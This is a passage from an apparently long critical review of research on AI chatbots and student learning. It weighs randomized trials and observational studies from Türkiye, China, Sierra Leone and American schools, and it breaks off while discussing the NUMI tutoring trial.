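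Google.org funded the review itself, which is a reason to look for favorable treatment, but the lukewarm conclusions about student tools are unlikely to help sell AI to schools. A more practical criticism is that the review's tables label each study's design but omit its funding and its authors' ties to the product, which could be added in one extra column.

### Peer review and older models

The tables mark only eight of the 52 papers as peer-reviewed, including two of the 32 new ones. This is an undercount, because the reference list places at least seven more of the new papers in journals or academic conference proceedings, which normally use peer review. One is the Learn Your Way study by Heldreth and colleagues, which the journal received on 7 January 2026 and accepted on 13 February. Even on a corrected count, most of the new papers have no sign of peer review in the review's references.

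The lack of peer review matters more for some papers than for others. Reviewers can catch a faulty analysis or make authors tone down a claim, but they can't increase the sample size of a finished experiment. The Learn Your Way study still has 60 participants and one-sided tests. A large preprint with a published analysis plan can be better evidence than a small journal article. The Stanford team's own checks also provide some of the scrutiny that preprints lack.

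The AI models in these studies are old by the field's standards. Four of the March studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. Among the new studies whose summaries name a model, two used GPT-4, six used GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and only two used GPT-5. Walker and colleagues edited their own text with much newer models, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

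Newer models make fewer mistakes in school subjects, so a study in which a chatbot's errors confused students may understate what a tutor could do today. But more capable models are also better at doing students' homework. The ALEKS study depends on word problems being easy to paste into a chatbot and interactive graphs being hard. Rismanchian and colleagues expect that to change as AI gets better at reading images and controlling a web browser. Once chatbots can plot the graphs too, students will be able to use them for both kinds of problem, and researchers will need a new comparison.

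## Do students learn less when AI does the work?

Students probably learn less when AI does practice work that they need to do themselves. In a randomized trial in Türkiye, students with an unrestricted chatbot solved more math problems during practice than students without one, but did worse on an exam they took without it. Records from an American math platform and from schools in one Chinese county also suggest that students learn less, although nobody assigned AI at random in either case. The evidence that students learn less is much stronger than the evidence about how much less they learn.

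### How skipping the effort could reduce learning

To solve a homework problem about two trains leaving different cities, a student has to work out which quantities matter, turn them into an equation, solve it and notice if the answer is absurd. A student who pastes the problem into a chatbot and copies the answer gets the homework mark without practicing any of these steps, all of which they will need in an exam. They also miss the effort of recalling a method, and that effort helps memory. Roediger and Karpicke showed in 2006 that people remember material longer if they test themselves on it than if they study it again.

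Students have always used tools to save effort, and they kept learning algebra after calculators arrived. Rismanchian and colleagues use two terms from psychology to distinguish two ways of relying on tools. In "cognitive offloading," a student gives a tool a narrow job, such as multiplication, but still chooses the method. In "cognitive surrender," a student accepts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The distinction depends on the lesson, since even a calculator gets in the way when a child is learning to multiply.

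If this explanation is right, AI should raise homework scores, reduce the time students spend on homework, and lower their scores on tests taken without it. Students who use AI but spend as much time on homework as before should lose little. Losses might grow over time, because a student who skipped last month's algebra will understand less of this month's.

### The trial in Türkiye

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with nearly 1,000 high school students. The researchers randomly assigned about 50 classes to one of three kinds of math practice. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced with whatever help their class had, and then everyone took an exam without help.

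| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | – | – |
| GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor, the same model with guardrails | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative changes, so if the textbook group averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, a 17% loss would put the GPT Base group at about 50.

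Many students asked GPT Base for the answer, which fits the explanation about lost practice. But GPT-4 got the practice problems right only about half the time, so some students may have done badly because they learned a wrong method. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints and withhold answers, as well as correct solutions supplied by teachers. Because it differed from GPT Base in both respects, the trial does not show which one protected its users.

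Students more than doubled their practice scores with GPT Tutor, but their exam results gave no evidence that they had learned more than students with a textbook. GPT Base lowered students' exam scores, but they did not think they had learned less.

Because the trial assigned students at random, it is the strongest evidence that AI itself caused a loss in learning. But students took the exam at the end of the same session, so it measured what they had just learned. The trial cannot show whether the gap would have grown or closed by the end of the year.

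### What changed on ALEKS after ChatGPT?

Researchers in the Turkish trial gave students a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues instead studied what students had done on their own since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could not see who used AI, so they looked for signs of its use in 3.2 million ALEKS interactions from 2015 to 2025.

The researchers compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Suppose both kinds took ten minutes in 2022, and in 2025 graph problems still take ten minutes but word problems take seven. A change that sped up all math work equally, such as a faster website, could not explain the three-minute gap. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in another.

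| Level of course | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

The college figure comes from a fall of 2.8% per quarter, which compounds to about 27% over 11 quarters (0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.73). Time on graph problems stayed about the same. The pattern by age also makes sense if AI is the cause, since older students do more of their work unsupervised.

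More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which math course a new student can take, and students take it either at home or with a proctor. Across 12.2 million answers, students at home became 12% faster on word problems relative to graph problems. Among supervised students, the relative speed did not change, and the confidence interval excludes a shift of much more than 3% in either direction. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, supervised students should have sped up too.

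To see whether students also knew less, Rismanchian and colleagues used questions that the placement test assigns at random, about one in every 30. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25% fall in odds is a smaller fall in percentage points. Suppose students would otherwise have answered 60% of word problems correctly:

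odds before = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50

odds after = 1.50 × 0.75 = 1.125

share correct after = 1.125 / (1 + 1.125) ≈ 53%

The loss in this example is seven percentage points. For an easier question that 80% of students would have got right, it is five points. The estimate is imprecise. For the question that 60% would have got right, the confidence interval runs from 46% correct, a severe loss, to just under 60%, a negligible one.

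### Could something other than AI explain the change?

The comparison assumes that, without AI, word problems and graph problems would have followed the same trend. For study time, this is not quite true, because college students were already becoming slower on word problems before ChatGPT, by about 0.7% per quarter relative to graph problems. Adjusting for that trend raises the estimated fall in study time from 27% to 36%.

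The assumption is harder to check for knowledge because those data begin in the third quarter of 2020. That leaves only nine full quarters before ChatGPT, all during the pandemic or soon after it. Rismanchian and colleagues found no significant difference in trends over that period. They also found no effect when they reran the analysis with false release dates in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. But the 2018 and 2019 dates come before the knowledge data start, so for this outcome those two reruns only test for a straight-line trend over the same few quarters.

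School closures are a plausible rival explanation. Students who entered college in 2024 were typically in eighth grade when American schools closed in 2020. If the closures hurt their reading more than their ability to use graphs, these students would do worse on word problems even if ChatGPT had never existed.

Rismanchian and colleagues point to the unsupervised tests to rule out such explanations. On those tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%, which would take a student from a 60% chance of answering correctly to about 74%. They argue that only AI could lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones. But weaker reading could have lowered the supervised scores while students' use of AI raised the unsupervised ones. The results are therefore strong evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI caused them to know less.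 Comparing word problems with long and short texts might help show whether AI or weaker reading lowered the supervised scores.

The knowledge result is also statistically fragile, though it is significant in the main analysis (p = 0.037). When the researchers randomly relabeled questions as word or graph problems, 5.6% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. A model with a sudden drop instead of a gradual decline gives an 18% fall in the odds, which is not significant. The study-time data and the placement tests cover different students, so nobody can check whether the students who copied homework answers did worse on the test. The study provides convincing evidence that students spent less time on work AI could do, and reasonable but inconclusive evidence that they learned less as a result.

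### Smaller experiments

Several small experiments measure outcomes that the larger studies don't. In Barcaui (2025), 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users had finished the presentation faster, but they got 57.5% of the test questions right, against 68.5% for the others. The gap, about 0.7 SD, suggests that the loss can last for weeks, but with only 85 students, the true loss could easily be smaller.

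Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 24 Canadian undergraduates. According to Walker and colleagues, beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the coding task but showed limited understanding of the code and the concepts behind it. A study this small can illustrate how a student might hand in working code without understanding it, but it can't show how often this happens.

Stadler and colleagues (2024) asked 91 university students to research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe, using either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding and gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. The study did not test what students could do later without the tool, so these results are evidence about the quality of their thinking during the task.

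The best known of these experiments is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, and recorded their brain activity. ChatGPT users remembered less of what they had written, and their recordings showed weaker connections between brain regions. Headlines about brain damage went far beyond these results, since a brain may well do less while a machine is writing the essay. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it, far too few to establish a lasting change.

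Lehmann and colleagues (2025) suggest why average results might look harmless. In their studies of programming students, those who had AI write solutions got through more topics but understood each one less well. Those who asked for explanations understood more but did not cover more topics. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even if AI helped one and hurt the other. Consistent with this, an exploratory analysis by Contractor and Reyes found that students who mainly had AI draft their essays lost their gains in quality once they wrote alone. But students largely chose how to use the tools, and those who ask for explanations may already be more interested in the subject.

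In three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), people who had received AI help with math or reading were less persistent, and did worse, on later tasks without it. If that also happens in schools, students might learn less both because they miss practice and because they become somewhat less willing to struggle with a problem.

### A much larger loss in China

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports learning losses far larger than any in the American data. The hub's Research Repository lists the paper, but the review does not include it. The paper dates from June 2026, the last month the review covers, so it may have come out too late to be screened.

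The study covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a county in central China. In June 2025, the local education authority surveyed them about when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The authority also supplied 30 months of exam scores, along with homework scores and the time between opening and submitting each assignment.

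Strömberg and colleagues compared students who started using AI in a given month with students who never started, looking at how much each group's scores had changed since the month before. If the new users' scores fell from 100 to 81 while the other students' scores rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 points.

| Outcome | Time since first use of AI | Estimated effect |
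|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6–10 months | −20% |
| High school entrance exam | 2 years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam | 2 years or more | −18% |

The average loss on the entrance exams across all AI users was only about 7%, because many had started using AI recently and the exams cover several years of material.

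The fall on the monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. It is this large partly because each student's score is an average over seven to nine subjects, and such averages vary less between students than single-subject scores do. In math alone the fall is 0.84 SD, which would move the same student to about the 20th percentile. The math drop is still several times as large as the gains from AI tutoring in Taiwan and Sierra Leone.

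Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20% is close to the 17% in the Turkish trial. The similarity is weaker support than it sounds, because a percentage of the average score depends on how hard the test is. Losing ten points is a 33% fall if the average is 30, but only 14% if it is 70.

The details are consistent with students skipping practice. Students who used AI up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it five hours or more lost 30%. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone who did not use AI. They had high homework scores but very low exam scores. Students with the highest earlier scores lost more (24%) than those with the lowest (16%), perhaps because they had been getting more out of their homework.

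### How far can the Chinese result be trusted?

Before they started using AI, students had almost the same scores as those who never used it, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. This makes it unlikely that AI merely attracted students who were already falling behind. But something else could have lowered students' scores just as they started using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another part of China. The child's grades might fall, and the child might turn to a chatbot for help at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the scores of students who did not use AI almost never fell by 20%, even in 2022 and 2023, when nearly everyone was still in that group. Demombynes accepts that such events could explain only a small part of the result.

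Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, raises three problems with the study's measurements: students reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the monthly exams. The last problem seems the least serious, because the estimated 23% loss was on exams that were identical across the county's schools, and outside experts set and mark the entrance exams.

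The reliance on self-reports is a bigger worry. Teachers told students to check when they had registered for an AI tool, but nobody verified the dates. Students may also hide their use. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 American undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. But if some of the Chinese students who said they had never used AI had used it, the true loss would probably be larger than the estimate.

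The size of the loss is the hardest thing to explain. The researchers calculate that AI saved students 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. It would be surprising if that alone cut exam scores by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an unusually effective way to learn, that students were probably also copying smaller weekday assignments, and that missed practice made lessons harder to follow. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure any of them.

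Some of the background data also look odd. The school records list about half the families as having a monthly income below 500 yuan, roughly $70, in a county where annual output per person is nearly $6,000. Income plays little part in the main analysis, so correcting it would probably change nothing important. But with results this dramatic, outside researchers need to check the underlying records, and then there needs to be a second study somewhere else.

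The loss also appears to be shrinking. Five months after starting, it fell from about 25% for students in early 2023 to about 16% for those in June 2025. Students and teachers may have been adapting, although Strömberg and colleagues could not test this directly.

Benjamin Riley's essay *The 50 Percent Problem*, which draws the most pessimistic conclusion, overstates the paper by claiming that AI is substantially harming half of all students. Half of the students who had used AI for more than five months appeared to hand their homework over to it completely, but a fifth of all students had never used AI and many others had only just started. So at most about 40% of all students appeared to hand over their homework this way.

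Riley has a stronger case against Blake Richards, a Google researcher who argued that AI users do as well as other students or better if one controls for study time. AI is supposed to cause harm mainly by reducing the time students spend on homework, so comparing only students who spent equal time leaves out most of the harm. Richards's point still matters for a student who wants to use AI without falling behind, because users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework had exam scores similar to those of non-users who spent as long. But those AI users chose to keep working, perhaps because their parents were watching or because they knew how to learn from a chatbot. A trial could test whether the time itself protects students by letting all of them use AI and requiring a random half to spend a full hour on their homework.

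## Do students learn more when AI explains and guides?

In several randomized trials, students who studied with AI later scored about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation higher than students who studied in other ways. In other trials they learned no more, and in one they learned less than students who took notes. The review distinguishes between using AI to support learning and using it to produce work. The main direct evidence for this distinction is a comparison of about 60 students who chose how to use a chatbot.

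### A new topic in 35 minutes

That comparison comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a randomized trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student got one of three topics that few of them knew much about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a short introductory text and access to the web. Half could also use AI, with ChatGPT already open on their computers. All the students then took a five-question test without any help. A week later they returned for a ten-question test and a second essay, again without help. They had not known there would be a second test, and hardly any had studied for it.

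On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and students with AI got 6.7 percentage points more, a gain of 0.27 SD. On a longer test a week later, both groups had forgotten some of the material, but the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. This smaller gap is also 0.27 SD because scores on the second test were less spread out. These averages include the third of the AI group who never opened ChatGPT. For students who used it because they were allowed to, the estimated gain on the first test is 0.40 SD.

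AI access did not significantly improve the essays that students wrote with it. On the second essay, which they wrote alone, graders gave the AI group higher marks for style and relevance, though not for overall quality.

Both groups spent the same time on the session, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. The AI group also enjoyed the session more. On the ALEKS math platform and in the Chinese schools, by contrast, students spent much less time on homework once they had AI. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result applies only to what students learn in a fixed amount of time. Students in a computer lab had little else to do with the time ChatGPT saved them, but students at home can stop working.

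Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. Students in the AI group were 12.6 points more likely to break the rules during that test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of their advantage. Cheating is a less likely explanation for the gain a week later, when the questions were different.

### Did it matter how students used ChatGPT?

Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify how students used ChatGPT, based on their chats. About half of the users (49%) worked with ChatGPT, mainly by having it explain concepts. Another 32% had it do the work for them, mainly by drafting the essay. The rest did both or chatted about something else. The table compares the first two groups with students who had no AI.

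| Outcome | Effect for students who sought explanations | Effect for students who had AI do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Essay written with AI | 0.05 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Unaided test, same day | 0.44 SD | 0.33 SD |
| Unaided test, a week later | 0.29 SD | 0.19 SD |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 0.22 SD | 0.02 SD |

Only the students who sought explanations still seemed to be ahead on both measures a week later, as the review's distinction predicts.

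The evidence for it is thin, however. Judging from the percentages, only about 36 students sought explanations and about 23 had ChatGPT do the work. With groups this small, a difference between them would have to be about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant, but it was 0.10 SD on the test a week later. Neither of the later gains for the students who sought explanations is significant by itself (p = 0.061 for the test and 0.216 for the essay). The students who had ChatGPT do the work also show no sign of the harm found in the Turkish trial, since their estimated test scores were higher than those of students without AI.

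The more basic problem is that access to ChatGPT was assigned at random, but students chose how to use it. Suppose that, without AI, students who like explanations would have scored 60 on the test and students who like shortcuts would have scored 50, and that the group without AI averaged 56. If ChatGPT raises everyone's score by 5 points, however they use it, students who like explanations would score 65 and students who like shortcuts would score 55. Compared with the average of 56, the first group would seem to have gained 9 points and the second to have lost 1, even though ChatGPT helped both equally.

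Researchers can adjust for grades and earlier test scores, but not easily for how curious a student was about carbon capture. The students who had ChatGPT do the work also spent 8% less time on the session, which could mean ChatGPT made them lazier or they were already in more of a hurry.

The analysis does not appear in the abstract or introduction of Contractor and Reyes's draft of March 2026, which reports the overall gain. (That draft also shows that the study was public well within the review's dates.)

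To test this idea properly, researchers would have to randomly assign how students use the tool, in a much larger trial. *Beyond Access* (2026) describes a more limited test, a four-week quasi-experiment in a statistics course that compared students with no AI, unrestricted AI, and AI with guidance on using it to learn. The guided students asked for reasoning and step-by-step help more often, but a student's group did not reliably predict unaided scores. A promising pattern appeared only when the researchers sorted students by how they had behaved, which brings back the problem of self-selection. Contractor and Reyes cite a more encouraging randomized experiment by Hou and colleagues (2026), in which guided study with AI worked better than unguided access.

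### Does skill with AI matter?

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), the other new trial of general-purpose chatbots, points to a different reason why some students gain more than others. In the trial, 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, videos, other people or anything else except a language model. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% of the points and the comparison group 48%, a gap of about a third of an SD.

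Several details make this gap hard to interpret. Twenty people dropped out of the comparison group, compared with nine from the ChatGPT group. The study understates the benefit of ChatGPT if those who left were struggling, because the remaining comparison group was then unusually strong, but overstates it if they were ambitious students who resented having to work without ChatGPT. Everyone could bring a page of notes to the exam, and students with ChatGPT may have used it to prepare theirs, so the exam was not entirely unaided. And because the course was about language models, the ChatGPT group could experiment on what they were studying, which they could not have done in chemistry.

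Anand and Idan found that "AI Interaction Competence" predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The term is theirs, and it means asking precise questions, checking the answers and refining the request. The finding makes sense, since a student who can't spot a wrong explanation may learn it. But the paper is inconsistent about how the skill was measured. Anand and Idan first list it among the traits that students rated in themselves before the study, then later say that they inferred it from students' behavior and didn't ask students to rate it. The skill also wasn't randomly assigned, so it could partly reflect patience or general carefulness.

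The experiment also tried three kinds of help for beginners with ChatGPT: a list of topics in a recommended order, an extra hour of study a day, and studying together. The list raised the average from 38% to 45%, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. Walker and colleagues call it "significant" in their text and "marginal" in their table, and the table matches the paper more closely. The extra hour made no difference. Anand and Idan also recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in how to question and check an AI, but they did not test this.

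### Guided lessons in Sierra Leone

Unlike college students who volunteer for a study, most 13-year-olds in class have not chosen to be there to learn. The most encouraging result from ordinary classrooms comes from a trial in Sierra Leone, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8. They randomly assigned half of the 48 math classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that coaches students through problems. Teachers were supposed to use it in half of their math lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours. According to Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI*, the average student used it for 15 hours.

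Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher in math (p = 0.029). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. The interval is wide for a trial of this size because Google assigned whole classes rather than individual students. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, 1,423 students had complete data and dropout was unrelated to the use of Gemini.

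The comparison classes had their usual math lessons. In the Gemini classes, students worked in pairs on goals that their teacher had set, used prepared prompts and discussed the work as a class. Many teachers told Google DeepMind (2026) that they had gone from being "lecturers" to being "facilitators" who walked around helping pairs. A teacher could make most of these changes using worksheets instead of AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that the whole package worked, but it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. A third set of classes, with pair work and no chatbot, would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from that of the other changes.

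Google DeepMind equates the gain of 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The number of years is this high because the conversion assumes that students normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. In a school system where students usually learn faster, the same gain would equal less time. Google DeepMind also reports larger gains in classes that met the 12-hour target, but their teachers may have been better organized in other ways.

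Students who were already good at math gained more. Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern. The quarter of students with the lowest grades or SAT scores gained only about 0.05 SD, while one of the higher quarters gained as much as 0.40 SD. Each quarter contained only about 50 students, so that pattern is uncertain. But if it holds, giving everyone the same AI tutor could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

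### Other trials with gains

Four more trials found some benefit from AI that supports learning. In Fischer and colleagues (2025), 334 German university students studied economics material for 25 minutes. Those with a chatbot that drew on the textbook did better than those with only the textbook, by 0.34 SD according to Contractor and Reyes. Students who could use the chatbot from the start also did better than those who had to wait ten minutes, which is surprising if students benefit from struggling first.

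Kao and colleagues (2025) studied 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan. Students who got questions and feedback from ChatGPT's Study Mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than students who gave each other feedback and students who had neither. If the students were split evenly, each of the three groups had only 30, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Ozturk and colleagues (2026) studied 28,833 undergraduates in an online economics course in Türkiye. During the semester, some received personalized messages from GPT-4o with feedback, encouragement and advice on what to study. Their midterm scores rose modestly. More of them sat the final exam, but their average score on it did not improve significantly. The messages may have persuaded weaker students to take an exam they would otherwise have skipped, which would pull the average down and hide a gain among the others.

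A seven-week trial by Google's LearnLM team and the company Eedi (2025) involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Students who received tutoring messages written by an AI did at least as well as those who received messages written by a human tutor, and they were better at applying what they had learned to new topics. Human tutors checked the AI's messages, so the result suggests AI could help tutors teach more students, but it provides little evidence about how well children learn from a chatbot on their own.

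### Trials without gains

Two older trials in the review are stronger evidence against AI explanations than the four small new ones by Henze, Rotter, Singh, Taneja and their colleagues.

In one of the older trials, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) asked 344 English students aged 14 and 15 to study two passages. The researchers told them to read actively and aim for understanding, so the trial tested learning support. Students who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only used the chatbot. Yet the students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. Note-taking makes students decide what matters and put it in their own words. A newer model might explain better than GPT-3.5, which the chatbot ran on, but a better explanation doesn't replace that work.

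The other trial, by Chen and colleagues (2025), lasted a semester. Some of the 155 students in an American discrete math course got early access to an AI tutor that commented on their proofs. Early access improved their homework but not their exam scores. A trial of this size could easily miss a gain of 0.20 SD, so the tutor may still have raised exam scores a little.

UMass Amherst reports a similar result from a study by Rojas and colleagues, which compared two sections of an economics course. One section used AI with structured guidance, and the other was not allowed to use AI. Students in the AI section were more engaged and confident, but their exam scores were no different. With 57 students in all, only a very large difference in scores would have shown up.

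Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test taken without it. So access to AI can hinder learning even when the task is to learn something new.

### The college assistant that seemed to lower grades

The most alarming result appeared in October 2026, after the review's cut-off. The University of Maryland had built a study assistant that ran on GPT-4o and drew on each course's materials, and it asked its education researchers to test the assistant before offering it to all students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, report a randomized trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in fall 2025. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37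 SD lower in sections with the assistant than in sections without it. Participation in online coursework, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. Students whose parents had not gone to college appeared to lose more than twice as much as others.

But an education professor points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. With so little use, Bartanen would have expected no effect.

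Simple arithmetic supports Bartanen's doubts. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, though the difference is not significant at the 5% level. If the assistant harmed only the 15% who used it, their grades must have fallen by about 1.9 SD (0.29 / 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. The same calculation for participation gives a fall of 6 SD, which is absurd. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* even reports that the findings held for students who had access to the assistant but never used it.

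Something else must explain most of the difference. Instructors with the assistant may have taught differently, or their students may have felt freer to use other chatbots. Chance is also a strong possibility because only 15 instructors had the assistant. Instructors generally set their own quizzes and grade their own students, so a few strict graders in one group, or a few who put little coursework online, could shift the averages considerably.

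The trial wasn't much of a test of guided learning either. Instructors could set the assistant to lead students toward an answer instead of giving it, but only two had that setting on at the end of the semester. Almost three quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, told Palmer that the study had no clear findings (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026). The university has put the wider release on hold.

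The Hechinger Report contrasted this trial with another of Liu's studies in *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). In the other study, Arizona middle schoolers who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, a math site with an AI tutor, scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The results conflict less than the headline suggests, because the Arizona students who practiced more may have been more motivated, and most of the Maryland students never tried their assistant.

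### Is "explain, do not produce" good advice?

The evidence against giving students unrestricted chatbots is stronger than the evidence for giving them chatbots that guide. In the randomized trial in Türkiye, students with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than students with a textbook, while those whose chatbot gave hints did no better than the textbook group.

In a March study, Blasco and Charisi (2025) randomly assigned 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain to use either a chatbot that reasoned step by step or one that gave only the solution. The students who saw the reasoning performed better. This suggests that explanations help students more than answers alone, at least within a one-hour session. The study doesn't show that either chatbot is better than working without AI.

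The advice is also less clear in practice than it sounds. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain every step of a homework problem ends up with a full solution. Another might ask for a full solution, study it, and solve the next problem alone. A language model classifying their chats could easily label the first student as learning and the second as having AI do the work, even though the second may learn more.

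Schools therefore have good reason to tell students not to let AI do their practice for them, but much less reason to promise that students will learn more if AI explains the material, especially if the explanation replaces taking notes or solving problems.

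## What do trials in American schools show?

In the larger studies of American schools, programs that include an AI tool raised later test scores by 0 to 0.12 SD. Where scores rose, it is often unclear whether the AI caused the increase. Apart from the ALEKS study, the review's studies of American schoolchildren tested the products in the first four rows of this table. The review does not include the Khanmigo trial in the last row.

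| Product | Compared with | Students | Length | Effect on later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUMI's AI tutor for math | The same website without AI | 6,997 | One class period | About zero |
| Coursemojo for English, Tennessee | Schools without it | 2,045 | One school year | 0.12 SD |
| Coursemojo for English, Texas | Schools without it | 2,771 | One school year | 0.07 SD |
| Learn Your Way, an AI-adapted textbook | An ordinary digital textbook | 58 | One session | Roughly 0.5 SD |
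| Khan Academy with the AI tutor Khanmigo | Usual remedial math lessons | About 2,500 | Two school years | 0.06 SD a year |

The NUMI and Khanmigo trials both took place in Hamilton County, Tennessee, which includes Chattanooga, and two researchers worked on both. Most of the randomized evidence on AI tutors in ordinary American classrooms therefore comes from one school district.

### One class period with NUMI

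NUMI is a math practice website that a University of Toronto team built for research. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports on 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 who used it for one class period in March 2026. About a week later, 6,327 of them took a four-question test in class.

All the students watched short videos, answered practice questions and could read worked solutions. The website also made three independent random assignments for each student:

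- **Topic.** Each grade had two topics, such as fraction division and percent problems in grade 6. A student practiced one of them, but the test had two questions on each.
- **AI or no AI.** Students with AI could click a button for help with the first step. After a wrong answer, the tutor led them through the solution, asking a question at each step. Students without AI just saw the worked solution.
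- **Rule for moving on.** Half the students had to get three questions in a row right before they could go on to the next exercise. The other half could move on much sooner.

The trial therefore measures what an AI tutor adds to ordinary practice software, which is a tougher test than comparing AI with a textbook. Oreopoulos and colleagues expected the tutor to work best under the three-in-a-row rule, because students who can't move on until they get three answers in a row right have more reason to study an explanation than students who can skip past a mistake.

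The paper's estimates imply the following averages. The first four rows describe the first practice exercise.

| | No AI, flexible | AI, flexible | No AI, three in a row | AI, three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 5.2 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Share answered correctly | 43% | 50% | 35% | 46% |
| Minutes spent | 9.0 | 10.6 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Got three in a row right | 30% | 28% | 58% | 57% |
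| Later test, practiced topic | 39% | 37% | 37% | 39% |
| Later test, other topic | 34% | 32% | 32% | 33% |

Students with AI worked more slowly and more accurately. The three-in-a-row rule made students practice far more, and nearly twice as many got three in a row right, but students under the rule did no better on the test. One reason may be that getting three in a row is partly luck. A student who learns nothing and gets each question right 40% of the time has about a 31% chance of getting three in a row within ten questions.

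The tutor made the clearest difference just after a mistake. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students without AI got their next attempt right 32% of the time, and students with AI were right 8.5 percentage points more often. Students with AI also needed 2.2 attempts instead of 3.2 to get back to a correct answer, but they took 8.2 minutes instead of 5.3.

These comparisons are less reliable than the rest of the trial, because they include only students who made mistakes, and the AI affected which students made them. They also count every mistake separately, so a student who guessed wrong ten times counts ten times. Some students with AI had also clicked the first-step button before their next attempt. That button could account for most of the AI group's advantage after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second, the advantage was 9.4 percentage points, and Oreopoulos and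 colleagues estimate that at least 5.9 of those points came from something else, probably the step-by-step help.

### Did NUMI's tutor help students learn?

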